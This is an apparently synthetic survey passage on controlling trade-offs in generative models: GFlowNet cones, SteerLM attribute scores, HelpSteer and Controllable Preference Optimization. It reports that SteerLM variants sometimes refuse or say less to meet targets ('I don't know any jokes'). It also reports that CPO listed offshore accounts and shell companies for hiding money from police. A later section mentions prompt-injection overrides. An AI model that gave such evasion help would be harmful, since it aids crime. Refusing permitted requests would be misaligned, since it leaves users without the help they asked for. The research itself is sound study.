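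Designers usually want good objects more often than this, so they raise the reward to a power, β. Roy and colleagues set β to 60. At that setting, B would appear about once in 1.3 million draws, but an object whose reward is 1 per cent below the best would still be 55 per cent as likely to be drawn as the best one.

The objects here are molecules. The model starts with nothing and repeatedly adds a fragment from a fixed library or a link between fragments, until it chooses to stop. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule, so training has to divide the molecule's reward among them. For every sequence it aims for

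Z × (probability of the steps) = (reward of the molecule) × (share of the reward given to this sequence),

where Z is the model's estimate of the sum of all rewards. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The shares for one molecule add up to 1, so if the equation holds everywhere, the model produces each molecule with probability reward/Z.

Each molecule is scored on two objectives, both roughly between 0 and 1. One is how strongly it should bind to a protein called sEH, as predicted by another trained model. The other is QED, a standard formula for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. Because both scores only approximate what a chemist cares about, Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* for sampling a varied set of candidates, which is more likely to include one that survives laboratory tests.

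### A cone around the requested direction

*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) had already suggested giving such a model either weights or the desired objective values as an extra input. Jain and colleagues built the version with weights, drawing them at random throughout training so that one network learns the sampling rule for all of them. Roy and colleagues used this version as their baseline.

Their own version takes a direction d, and a molecule with scores r₁ and r₂ earns

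r₁ + r₂ if the cosine of the angle between (r₁, r₂) and d is at least c, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is 1 when the scores lie on the ray through d and falls as they move away from it, so the accepted outcomes form a cone around the ray. In the running example, with d = (1,1) and c = 0.9, B and D lie on the ray and have rewards of 8 and 4. A and C have a cosine of 0.71, which is below c, so their reward is 0. The model returns B two-thirds of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 60.

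Inside the cone only the sum counts, which can favour replies near the edge. A reply that scored (7,3) would have a cosine of 0.93 and a sum of 10, so it would beat B even though the user asked for an even balance. Roy and colleagues therefore multiply the sum by a factor that falls from 1 on the ray to 0.2 at the edge of the cone. This lowers the reward for (7,3) to about 3.2, so B wins again. They also used a much narrower cone in their experiments, with c = 0.98, which for the direction (1,1) accepts ratios between about 2:3 and 3:2.

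A cone specifies the ratio between the objectives but not their levels, so requests for (8,8) and (2,2) are identical. It also lacks the guarantee of an achievement function. Suppose the model had a reply scoring (9,3) in place of B. Its cosine with (1,1) is 0.894, just outside the wider cone, so only D would receive a reward. The model would return D even though (9,3) dominates it.

### Seven landscapes

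To vary the shape of the front without changing anything else, Roy and colleagues blocked off parts of the chart of outcomes by setting the reward of any molecule that fell there to zero. This gave seven landscapes, one without blocked regions and six with them. They trained each model three times per landscape and measured three things:

- the correlation between the numbers in the request and the scores of the resulting molecules, averaged over the objectives;
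- coverage, the entropy of how the molecules spread over reference points along the front, which is higher when the spread is more even;
- the average distance from each reference point to the nearest molecule, where lower is better.

| Landscape | Correlation: weights | Correlation: goals | Coverage: weights | Coverage: goals | Distance: weights | Distance: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained | 0.905 | 0.967 | 2.170 | 2.472 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
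| Restrained, no dent | 0.673 | 0.953 | 1.913 | 2.242 | 0.316 | 0.310 |
| Concave (dented) | 0.830 | 0.926 | 1.563 | 1.997 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Sharply concave | 0.855 | 0.915 | 1.629 | 1.918 | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| Multi-concave | 0.700 | 0.946 | 1.867 | 2.380 | 0.152 | 0.173 |
| 4 dots | 0.768 | 0.928 | 1.521 | 2.270 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| 16 dots | 0.770 | 0.948 | 1.610 | 2.262 | 0.109 | 0.115 |

Conditioning on goals gave better correlation and coverage than conditioning on weights in every landscape. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the coverage on the concave landscape corresponds to an even spread over about 4.8 reference points for weights and 7.4 for goals. The weight-conditioned model tended to generate molecules at the two ends of the dented fronts, as the theory of weighted sums predicts.

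The distances are almost equal, and in five of the seven landscapes the weight-conditioned model was slightly closer. Roy and colleagues explain that this model still produces a few molecules in the middle of the front, and the measure counts only the nearest one. It produces them because a GFlowNet gives every molecule with a positive reward some chance of being sampled, whereas a method that always returned the highest weighted sum would leave the dent empty. A chemist who can generate thousands of molecules and discard most of them will therefore find compromises with either model, but goals work better for someone who wants most of the output to match one request.

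The results do not isolate the effect of dents, because goal conditioning also did better than weight vectors on landscapes without them. The largest gap in correlation, 0.28, is on the restrained landscape without a dent, compared with 0.10 on the concave one. The measure itself may explain part of this, because a goal direction, unlike a weight vector, specifies the proportions the scores should have.

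The scoring also favours goals more directly. Roy and colleagues discarded every molecule that fell outside its goal's cone before scoring the goal-conditioned model, but they counted all the weight-conditioned model's molecules, because that model has no cone. The cone is so narrow that the remaining molecules are almost certain to correlate with the request. The correlations for goals therefore describe what a user has after filtering, and the user must generate extra samples to replace the discarded ones.

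The baseline was also only one way of using weights. Jain and colleagues had tried a Tchebycheff rule, which can in principle reach points where the trade-off front is dented, but the weighted sum performed better on a string-writing task and on molecules. They suspected that the Tchebycheff rule's less smooth rewards made learning harder. *Sample-efficient Multi-objective Molecular Optimization with GFlowNets* (2023) also considers both rules for a weight-conditioned GFlowNet.

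### A second comparison, with a different result

Chen and Mauch (2023), in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets*, tested both kinds of input again on the molecule task, without blocked regions. For binding and drug-likeness, coverage was 1.88 with weights and 1.84 with goals, and the distance to the front was 0.20 for both. Over all six pairs of objectives, weights had the better coverage in three, goals in one, and two were tied at zero. (The paper's table gives both columns the weight-conditioned model's label, but the second is evidently the goal-conditioned one.)

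The results probably differ mainly because the teams counted different molecules. Chen and Mauch measured coverage only on the molecules that no other generated molecule dominated, whereas Roy and colleagues counted every molecule inside its cone. If a model puts most of its output at the ends of the front and a little in the middle, Chen and Mauch's measure can miss the imbalance. The two results are compatible if conditioning on weights finds much the same front but puts more of the samples at its ends. Chen and Mauch also used a smaller network and half as many training steps.

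Their own method uses neither input. Training pushes the model to give equal probability to every non-dominated candidate in a batch and none to the rest, so in the running example A, B and C would each appear a third of the time. They tested it on a 32-by-32 grid, small enough to compute the true front exactly. For a pair of objectives with a dented front, coverage was 3.44 with the new method and 2.73 with the weight-conditioned model. The distance to the front was practically zero with the new method and 0.016 with the weight-conditioned model. But the user can't ask for a particular part of the front and must pick from whatever the model generates.

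### Directions with nothing in them

The narrow cone around the direction (3,1) contains none of the four replies. A comes closest with a cosine of 0.95, and B and D have 0.89. Every reply therefore gets a reward of zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. A GFlowNet should then sample every object with equal probability, so the user would get A, B, C or D at random. For molecules, this means the output of an untrained model. Roy and colleagues point out that such molecules do no harm, since a program can recognise and remove them, but they waste samples. For the same preference for helpfulness, an achievement function would return A, with a score showing how far it missed the target.

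Even reachable cones are hard to learn because most molecules receive no reward early in training. Training only on newly generated molecules was unstable, so Roy and colleagues trained on a buffer of the last 100,000 constructions. They also relabelled some of the molecules that missed their cone with the direction those molecules had reached, much as Pareto Conditioned Networks do with returns. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) cites Retrospective Backward Synthesis (2024) as a later remedy for the same shortage of rewards.

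To avoid spending training on empty cones, Roy and colleagues added a table of directions that records which ones seem feasible:

1. For the first quarter of training, the program draws directions uniformly from the table. It counts how many molecules land closer to each direction than to any other.
2. From then on, it draws a direction a tenth as often if it has already tried that direction and no molecule has ever landed nearest to it.
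3. After three quarters of training, it freezes the table, so that the model can adjust to a fixed set of requests.

With two objectives the table made little difference, because few directions were empty. With three and four objectives, the share of molecules that reached their cone rose as soon as the program began using the table. The table only changes which directions the program draws, so a user who enters an empty direction still gets random molecules. Users could instead choose a direction from the table, as they could choose from the stored returns of a Pareto Conditioned Network.

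In the table, Roy and colleagues compare the two models with more objectives, adding how easy the molecule is to synthesise and a penalty for molecular weights above 300. With four objectives, the correlation was 0.612 for the weight-conditioned model and 0.893 for the goal-conditioned one. Coverage was 4.734 and 6.320 respectively, equivalent to an even spread over about 114 and 556 reference points. The goal-conditioned model's samples were also closer to the front, at a distance of 0.303 against 0.370. With two objectives, the correlations had been 0.904 and 0.961, so the weight-conditioned model lost far more control as objectives were added.

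The table needs one entry for each direction, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With ten levels per objective, it would have 19 entries for two objectives and about 57 million for eight. Roy and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a second GFlowNet that builds a promising direction one coordinate at a time, but left this for future work.

### Stating limits when rewards accumulate

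In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) notes that hard limits are easy to impose on a GFlowNet because the reward comes only once, at the end, and can be set to zero for any output that violates them. When rewards accumulate over many steps, limits on the totals need a more demanding procedure that adjusts penalties during training.

In the thesis, Roy's team also trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while obeying rules such as keeping a marker in view and staying out of lava. They first tried seven penalty strengths for each rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still navigated well, and with three rules none of the 343 did. The team then specified how often each behaviour should occur and let the program adjust the penalties. With five rules, the agent obeyed them all but never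 learned to reach the goal. It did both once the team also required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of attempts. The program still maximises a weighted sum at any moment, but it calculates the weights from target levels that a person can understand.

Roy concludes that conditional models let users wait to choose a trade-off until they use the model, but take more computation to train. He adds that hard limits can cover even the most complex fronts. The experiments support this only after filtering, and only for directions that contain molecules.

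### Generative design since 2025

*Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (Steinberg, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2025) avoids the hard edge of the cone. Its system, A-GPS, is meant for designs such as proteins, where every evaluation is expensive. The user names a desired outcome, and the program keeps only its direction from a fixed baseline, so (8,8) and (2,2) are again the same request if the baseline is (0,0). Two classifiers guide the generator. One estimates the probability that no design evaluated so far dominates the new one. The other estimates whether the design fits the direction, and it learns this by distinguishing true pairs of designs and directions from shuffled ones.

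Because neither classifier sets the reward to zero outside a fixed region, the generator should still prefer non-dominated designs when given an empty direction. In the case where (9,3) replaces B, one classifier would favour (9,3) and the other D. Steinberg and colleagues report that A-GPS performed well against competing methods on synthetic problems and protein design. They also write that any weight vector can be rescaled into a direction and back, although the same numbers can select different designs when used as weights than when used as a direction.

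Other recent work has stayed with weights or moved to logical operators. In *Routing by Reaching*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe these as the two main strategies for GFlowNets with several objectives. They combine separate models, each trained on one objective, without further training. At each construction step, their method blends the models' probabilities for the next action, weighting each model by how likely it was to reach the current unfinished object. They prove that this gives exactly the right distribution for weighted sums with β at 1. On a test grid with five objectives, the total error was 0.003, against 0.048 for the weight-conditioned model of Jain and colleagues.

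One of the logical operators can find B. It gives each object a probability proportional to p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities under the two models, so an object needs a reasonable probability under both. A model trained on helpfulness alone returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.625, 0.25, 0 and 0.125, and a model trained on brevity swaps the probabilities of A and C. The combination gives A and C zero probability, B two thirds and D one third, the same result as the cone around (1,1) with β at 1. The user gets a balanced reply without naming a target, but cannot adjust how far this operator leans towards either objective. Blending with such operators is also only approximate. On the grid, its total error for three pairs of objectives lay between 0.136 and 0.229, on a scale where 2 means no overlap with the correct distribution.

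## SteerLM: attribute scores written into the prompt

A language model can read target scores as ordinary text, so it needs no special input for them. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) give the model a question and a line of scores, such as "quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0", and it writes a reply to match.

The SteerLM paper presents its method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward. RLHF usually combines all the qualities of a reply into one reward, so users cannot adjust humour or toxicity separately after training.

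### Four training steps

1. **Train a predictor.** Open Assistant is a public collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings. Dong and colleagues chose seven of its attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A language model then learned to write out the scores for a given question and reply.
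2. **Label the data.** The predictor scored the Open Assistant replies again, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters. It also scored 348,600 conversations from another dataset, HH-RLHF, which had no attribute ratings.
3. **Fine-tune on the scores.** A fresh copy of the base model learned to produce each reply from the question and the reply's scores. The loss is the cross-entropy that Pareto Conditioned Networks also use.
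4. **Sample and fine-tune again.** The team listed every combination of scores in the training data that had a quality of 9. They drew combinations from this list at random, asked the model for replies with those scores, and had the predictor score the results. The model then trained on its own replies, labelled with the scores they had earned.

Step 3 lets the model learn from bad replies as well as good ones, because each reply is labeled by quality. Step 4 relabels replies that miss their target scores, much as Pareto Conditioned Networks do.

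Dong and colleagues measured each part's contribution by having GPT-4 grade replies to 80 questions against those of ChatGPT 3.5. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without attribute scores reached 79.7 per cent of ChatGPT's total. Adding the human ratings to the prompt raised this to 96.2 per cent, and the full method reached 104.2 per cent. Step 4 added only half a point. GPT-4 tends to favour long replies, and SteerLM's were the longest, but human judges also preferred them to ChatGPT's. The test used a single target, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, so it measured the quality of the replies but not how closely they followed other targets.

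### The HelpSteer attributes

Models trained on Open Assistant were sometimes inaccurate or wordy, so NVIDIA collected its own ratings. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,120 replies that about 200 people in the United States rated from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes.

| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully matches the request |
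| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | Written in an expert's language |
| Verbosity | As concise as it can be | Very long or detailed for the request |

The default target for this version was 4 on all five attributes, with creativity, humour and toxicity at 0. A year later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lowered the default to 2 for complexity and verbosity and kept the other three at 4. Replies in the new dataset were about three times as long, and asking for the maximum on every attribute gave worse results. The new defaults of 2 are close to the dataset's averages of 1.7 for complexity and 2.0 for verbosity.

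Changing one score at a time moves the replies in the expected direction. In the 2023 version, raising the verbosity score lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score had a much smaller effect, increasing the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. In the original SteerLM, raising the toxicity score from 0 to 9 on 100 provocative prompts increased the average toxicity measured by a separate detector from 0.063 to 0.104. These figures don't measure whether a reply requested at verbosity 1 would be rated 1, which a later section covers.

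### What the model learns from the scores

For a question x, let P(y|x) be the share of reply y among the replies in the training data. Let P(a|x,y) be the probability that the reply is labelled with the scores a. A training example that combines this reply with these scores then occurs with frequency P(a|x,y) × P(y|x). The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the shares of the replies that carry the label a, so a perfectly trained model gives

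P(y|a,x) = P(a|x,y) × P(y|x) / P(a|x),

where P(a|x) is the total frequency of the label a. This is Bayes' rule. The probability of a reply is proportional to how well it fits the scores times how common it was to begin with. The formula for return-conditioned agents has the same form, with returns in place of scores.

Suppose the training data for the running example are 60 per cent A (10,0), 2 per cent B (4,4), 8 per cent C (0,10) and 30 per cent D (2,2), all with exact labels. Only B matches the target (4,4), so its probability given that target is 0.02/0.02 = 1. The model therefore always returns B, even though B is rare and no weights would select it. Likewise, any reply in the data with unique scores is always returned when those scores are the target, whether or not the reply is supported.

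For the target (2,2), the same calculation returns D, as goal programming does, even though B dominates D. A user who asks for modest helpfulness gets it, which explains why the default targets set helpfulness to the maximum. Exact matching is an advantage for attributes such as verbosity, where a user may want a specific level.

For the target (8,8), no reply fits, and the formula gives 0/0. The training data contain no example of how to respond. The model will still write a reply, but that reply will depend on what it learned from other questions.

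In practice, labels contain errors. Even after discarding about half of all ratings, HelpSteer2 reports rater agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The next table shows what the formula gives if the errors on each attribute follow a bell curve, ignoring the limits of the scale at 0 and 10.

| Target | Exact labels | Typical error of 1 point | Typical error of 2 points |
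|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | B always | B 78%, D 22% | B 15%, D 84% |
| (2,2) | D always | D almost always | D 98%, B 2% |
| (8,8) | Undefined | B almost always | B 68%, A 23%, D 7%, C 3% |

With two-point rating errors, a request for B mostly returns D. D is fifteen times as common as B, and raters mistake it for a (4,4) so often that the mislabeled copies of D outnumber the real (4,4) replies. A request can therefore reach a non-supported reply in principle, but if that reply is also rare, the labels must be accurate.

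The errors also give the target (8,8) a defined distribution of replies, because any reply might receive those scores by mistake. But even with two-point errors, only about one training example in 46,000 would be labelled (8,8), so a real model would have almost no examples to learn from.

### SteerLM 2.0

The HelpSteer2 team noted that nothing in the original method explicitly makes replies follow the requested scores. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the distribution in the formula only if the training data have the right mix of questions, replies and scores, which they generally do not. SteerLM 2.0 therefore calculates the distribution and trains the model towards it:

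1. The existing SteerLM model receives a question and the desired scores and writes ten replies.
2. Each reply gets a weight of P(a|x,y) × P(y|x) / Q(y|a,x). The reward model supplies the first factor, a model fine-tuned without scores supplies the second, and Q is the probability that the existing SteerLM model gives to the reply.
3. The program rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Training then makes a reply more likely if its weight exceeds the share the model currently gives it, and less likely if it falls short.

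Suppose the existing model answers a request for (4,4) with five copies of B and five of D, and label errors are typically one point. Before rescaling, each B has a weight of 1 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each D has 0.018 × 0.30/0.5 = 0.011. The five copies of B therefore receive 78 per cent of the total weight, as in the table, and training moves the model from an even split towards that share.

The reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, so SteerLM 2.0 uses a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed range, to turn that number into a probability for each possible score. For a reply in the middle of the scale, the standard deviation is a tenth of the scale, which matches the one-point error in the table. Because the distribution gives nearly every score some probability, SteerLM 2.0 can rank the ten replies even when none meets the target.

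The team ran two rounds on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 20,000 questions in each round. The table shows the 2024 results on three benchmarks in which a language model judges the replies.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without scores | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.10 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 1 | 8.24 | 31.10 | 38.8 | 1,523 |
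| SteerLM 2.0, round 2 | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, SteerLM 2.0 scored highest in the comparison, ahead of Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B, which scored 8.16. SteerLM 2.0 showed no gain over SteerLM on the other two benchmarks, and the differences are within or close to the margin of error.

None of the benchmarks measured whether replies match the scores the user requested, which is what SteerLM 2.0 was built to improve. The team also trained it on only one target, the default scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, although they acknowledged that in theory the training should cover many combinations. The average reply length at a verbosity of 2 is close to the HelpSteer2 average of 1,493 characters, but the model fine-tuned without scores wrote replies of about the same length.

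### Is a short, perfect summary possible?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object that SteerLM lets users request scores that may be incompatible. Their example is a request to summarise "Romeo and Juliet" with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. They argue that a helpful summary in very few words may be difficult or impossible to write, and that SteerLM may then produce uncontrolled replies. They propose a rival method, Directional Preference Alignment, in which the user gives a direction that acts as weights.

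HelpSteer's guidelines define verbosity relative to what the user asked for, so two replies of equal length can get different scores if they answer different questions. A plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, and it may also be all the user needs. One sample reply in the guidelines summarises a paragraph about blue light in two sentences and scores 4 on helpfulness and 2 on verbosity. But the user had asked for two sentences, so the sample doesn't show how a short reply would score when the request states no length.

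Still, a reply like "Two young lovers from feuding families marry in secret, a plan to reunite them goes wrong, and their deaths end the feud" could reasonably score high on helpfulness and very low on verbosity. These two scores also do not seem to conflict strongly in the ratings. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so on average longer replies were rated barely more helpful.

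Other combinations are harder to satisfy. A teacher writing wrong options for a quiz might want a reply with helpfulness 4 and correctness 0, but the two attributes have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the model has seen very few such replies. An answer with complexity 4 cannot be fully helpful to a child who asks what gravity is.

Dong and colleagues ran into a conflict between target scores when they asked SteerLM to "Tell me a joke" at different humour levels. With humour at 9 it told one, but at 6 or below it replied, "I don't know any jokes." If quality and helpfulness were still at their default of 9, the model followed the low humour score and gave an unhelpful reply. Dong and colleagues present this as useful for chatbots that have to stay formal. The reply is coherent, so "uncontrolled" is too strong a word, but the user did not choose which score the model would miss and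 was not warned that it could not meet the full target.

One possible answer to the objection is to allow only combinations of scores that occur in the data, as step 4 of SteerLM does. This works for Pareto Conditioned Networks because all their stored returns come from the same environment. With a language model, the achievable scores depend on the question. The data may well include replies that score 9 for both quality and humour because some users asked for jokes, but a question about tax law may have no such reply.

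A more reliable remedy is to sample several replies, score each with the attribute predictor, and choose one with an achievement function. For the target (8,8), if the samples included A, B and D, this method would return B, and B's negative score would show that no sampled reply met the target. The method requires generating several replies per question, depends on the predictor's accuracy, and can only choose among the replies the model samples.

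Designers could also extend SteerLM 2.0's training to unreachable targets, since its weights still rank the replies for those targets, but the HelpSteer2 experiments did not test this. Switching from targets to weight vectors removes the problem of impossible requests, but the model would then never return B.

### Comparisons on smaller models

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested whether feedback works better as words than as numbers. They started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model already fine-tuned for dialogue. GPT-3.5 sorted the model's replies into categories such as "Harmless and very helpful" and "Harmful". In their own method, ALT, the model received the category in words. In their version of SteerLM, it received the same judgment as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". Both methods repeated a cycle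 of generating replies, labelling them and training on them.

ALT increased the number of harmless and very helpful replies by 49 per cent and halved the number of harmful replies. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but mainly by becoming less helpful, refusing to answer or writing about something unrelated. Its share of helpful replies was no higher than the starting model's.

The target specified two requirements, and the model met the one it could meet by saying less, as with the joke. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model learns what "very helpful" means during pretraining but has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from the training examples. This was a reimplementation on a small model with a single task and GPT-3.5 as the only judge, so it is weak evidence of how NVIDIA's much larger models behave.

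In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus on a different weakness. A language model receives instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, so text elsewhere in the prompt can override the instructions, by accident or because an attacker wrote it. SteerLM's scores face the same risk because they are part of the prompt.

Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model with a separate input for control signals. During pretraining, the model receives features of the upcoming passage through this input and learns to rely on them. The text it is processing cannot change these features. The researchers report that this input steers the model more strongly than prompting or editing internal activations does, and that Mancelle-3B withstands adversarial prompts that defeat both of those methods.

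Mancelle-3B steered more strongly and was more robust than a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, without losing fluency. Its steering was competitive with that of the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much more robust, although it had trained on less than 5 per cent as many tokens. These results do not by themselves show how Mancelle-3B would compare with a model trained on attribute scores, as SteerLM is. A user can mark each of Mancelle-3B's 844 features as present, absent or unspecified. These features cover far more qualities than SteerLM's handful of attributes, but they have no levels, so a user cannot ask for a verbosity of 1 instead of 2.

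## Controllable Preference Optimization: holding some scores at a target

SteerLM learns from one labelled reply at a time, so its training never compares a reply that matches the requested scores with one that misses them. Preference optimization instead trains a language model on pairs of replies to the same question, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO) chooses the better reply in each pair according to the scores a user requests.

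### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a question, a better reply and a worse reply. For each reply it calculates

s = β log(current probability of the reply / reference probability of the reply).

The reference probability comes from a copy of the model saved before this training began, and β controls how far the model may move away from that copy. The loss for a pair is −log σ(s_better − s_worse), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both values of s are 0 and the loss is 0.69. When s is 2 higher for the better reply than for the worse one, the loss is 0.13.

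With several objectives, someone has to decide which reply is better overall. One way is to add up the ratings, but that is a weighted sum and has the gaps described earlier.

### Letting the request pick the better reply

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, train in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on replies with their scores written into the prompt, as SteerLM does. They then apply DPO to pairs in which the better reply is the one with the higher value of

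R = Σ ωᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the user controls objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if not.

Here pᵢ is the reply's rating on objective i, and cᵢ is the level the user requests. A controlled objective scores best when its rating equals the requested level, and an uncontrolled one scores better the higher its rating. The weights ω set the importance of each objective, and λ sets how heavily a miss is penalized. The paper defines the ω to sum to 1 and the λ to sum to 1, but the training used 0.5 for every λ.

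Suppose reply X scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and reply Y scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty. Both ω and λ are 0.5, and the user controls only helpfulness.

| Request | R for X | R for Y | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | X |
| Helpfulness 2 | 0.75 | 2 | Y |
| None | 4 | 3 | X |

If the pair appears in training with both requests, the model has to favour X under one request and Y under the other. Only the request in the prompt differs, so the model has to learn to use it. With no request, R is an ordinary weighted sum and CPO becomes DPO.

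The pair records which reply had the higher R but not by how much, so X's win by 0.25 counts as much in training as Y's win by 1.25.

### When the balanced reply wins

The running example has replies A (10,0), B (4,4), C (0,10) and D (2,2). Suppose the user requests a helpfulness of 4 and leaves brevity uncontrolled, with λ at 0.5. The table gives R for three ways of splitting ω between helpfulness and brevity.

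| Reply | 50/50 | 75/25 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −2.25 | −2.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.4 |

B can win, so CPO can favour a non-supported point. But B loses to C with equal weights, because C's six extra points of brevity outweigh its four-point shortfall from the requested helpfulness. B beats C only if 4λω₁ is greater than 6ω₂, where ω₁ is the weight on helpfulness and ω₂ the weight on brevity. Helpfulness therefore needs more than 75 per cent of the weight when λ is 0.5, and more than 60 per cent when λ is 1. A and D never beat B for this request.

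The designer fixes these weights when labelling the training pairs, so a user who finds that C keeps scoring highest cannot change them. The user can, however, control brevity as well. With a target of (4,4), B has an R of 0 and every other reply has a negative R, for any positive weights.

When the user controls every objective, R is the negative of the weighted sum of deviations that goal programming minimises. CPO therefore has the same weakness as goal programming and prefers D for the target (2,2).

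Unreachable targets are less of a problem in CPO than in SteerLM, because CPO can assign any target to a pair of replies and still rank them by their distance from it. For the target (8,8), B ranks first as long as helpfulness has between one third and two thirds of the weight, and outside that range A or C ranks first. The trained model still gives the user no sign that it missed the target.

### How closely the outputs followed the request

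Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 120,000 pairs. Most of the ratings came from GPT-4. They tested helpfulness on MT-Bench, honesty on HaluEval 2.0 (questions designed to expose made-up answers), and harmlessness on 200 prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10, and its average grades were close to those of human annotators.

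The table compares a model trained only through the first stage, one that then received ordinary DPO, and one that received the full CPO training.

| Requested level | Helpfulness: first stage | Helpfulness: plus DPO | Helpfulness: CPO | Honesty: first stage | Honesty: plus DPO | Honesty: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 8.07 | 6.86 |
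| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 8.50 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.56 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.78 | 8.80 |

Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control that the first stage had taught. The gap in helpfulness between replies requested at level 1 and at level 5 shrank from 2.15 points to 0.37, because DPO pushed towards good replies whatever level the prompt specified. With CPO the gap was 5.63 points. For harmlessness, which had only two levels, CPO scored 1.56 at the lower and 7.64 at the higher.

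The steps are uneven, however. Most of the change in helpfulness happened between levels 2 and 4, and requests for 4 and 5 gave almost the same result. Honesty was lower at level 3 than at level 2. CPO also barely raised the best scores. Its wider range comes from giving much worse replies when the prompt requests them. This shows that the model follows requests, but the added range is of little use to someone who wants a good compromise.

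### What happened to the other objectives

To test what a user gets in return for giving something up, Guo and colleagues requested level 5 on one objective at a time and measured all three. Curry-DPO, one of their baselines, trains on the objectives one after another.

| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
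| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

The formula is meant to maximise whatever the user leaves uncontrolled, but requesting harmlessness cut helpfulness to 4.09, and requesting helpfulness left harmlessness below DPO's level. The training data may be partly responsible. One dataset rates helpfulness and honesty and another rates harmlessness, so the model must have had few pairs from which to learn how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

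The paper's headline average for CPO is 7.69, well above every row here. It combines the best score in each column (7.11, 8.66 and 7.30), which came from three different requests. An operator could get all three only by knowing which kind of question was coming and changing the request to match. That is realistic for an application with a single purpose, but the operator of a general chatbot doesn't know in advance when a user will try to trick it. With any one of these requests, CPO did no better on average than Curry-DPO.

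These tests also don't show whether the method can reach non-supported points. Level 5 is the top of the scale, so −λ|p − 5| equals λp minus a constant, and R becomes a weighted sum again. In the running example, requesting a helpfulness of 10 leads to A or C, never B. Only requests below the top can favour B, and the paper reports only the controlled objective for those requests.

In one example, Guo and colleagues asked the model how to hide money from the police. When they requested scores of 5 for helpfulness and honesty, it listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When they also requested a 5 for harmlessness, it suggested legal ways to protect savings. They warn that users could deliberately request harmful replies, so developers may need to restrict who can set the scores.

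They also varied the two kinds of weights. Raising λ strengthened control, but quality improved at first and then fell. They recommend a λ of about 0.4. At that value, B in the running example would need 79 per cent of the weight on helpfulness to beat C.

### Conditioning images on wins, ties and losses

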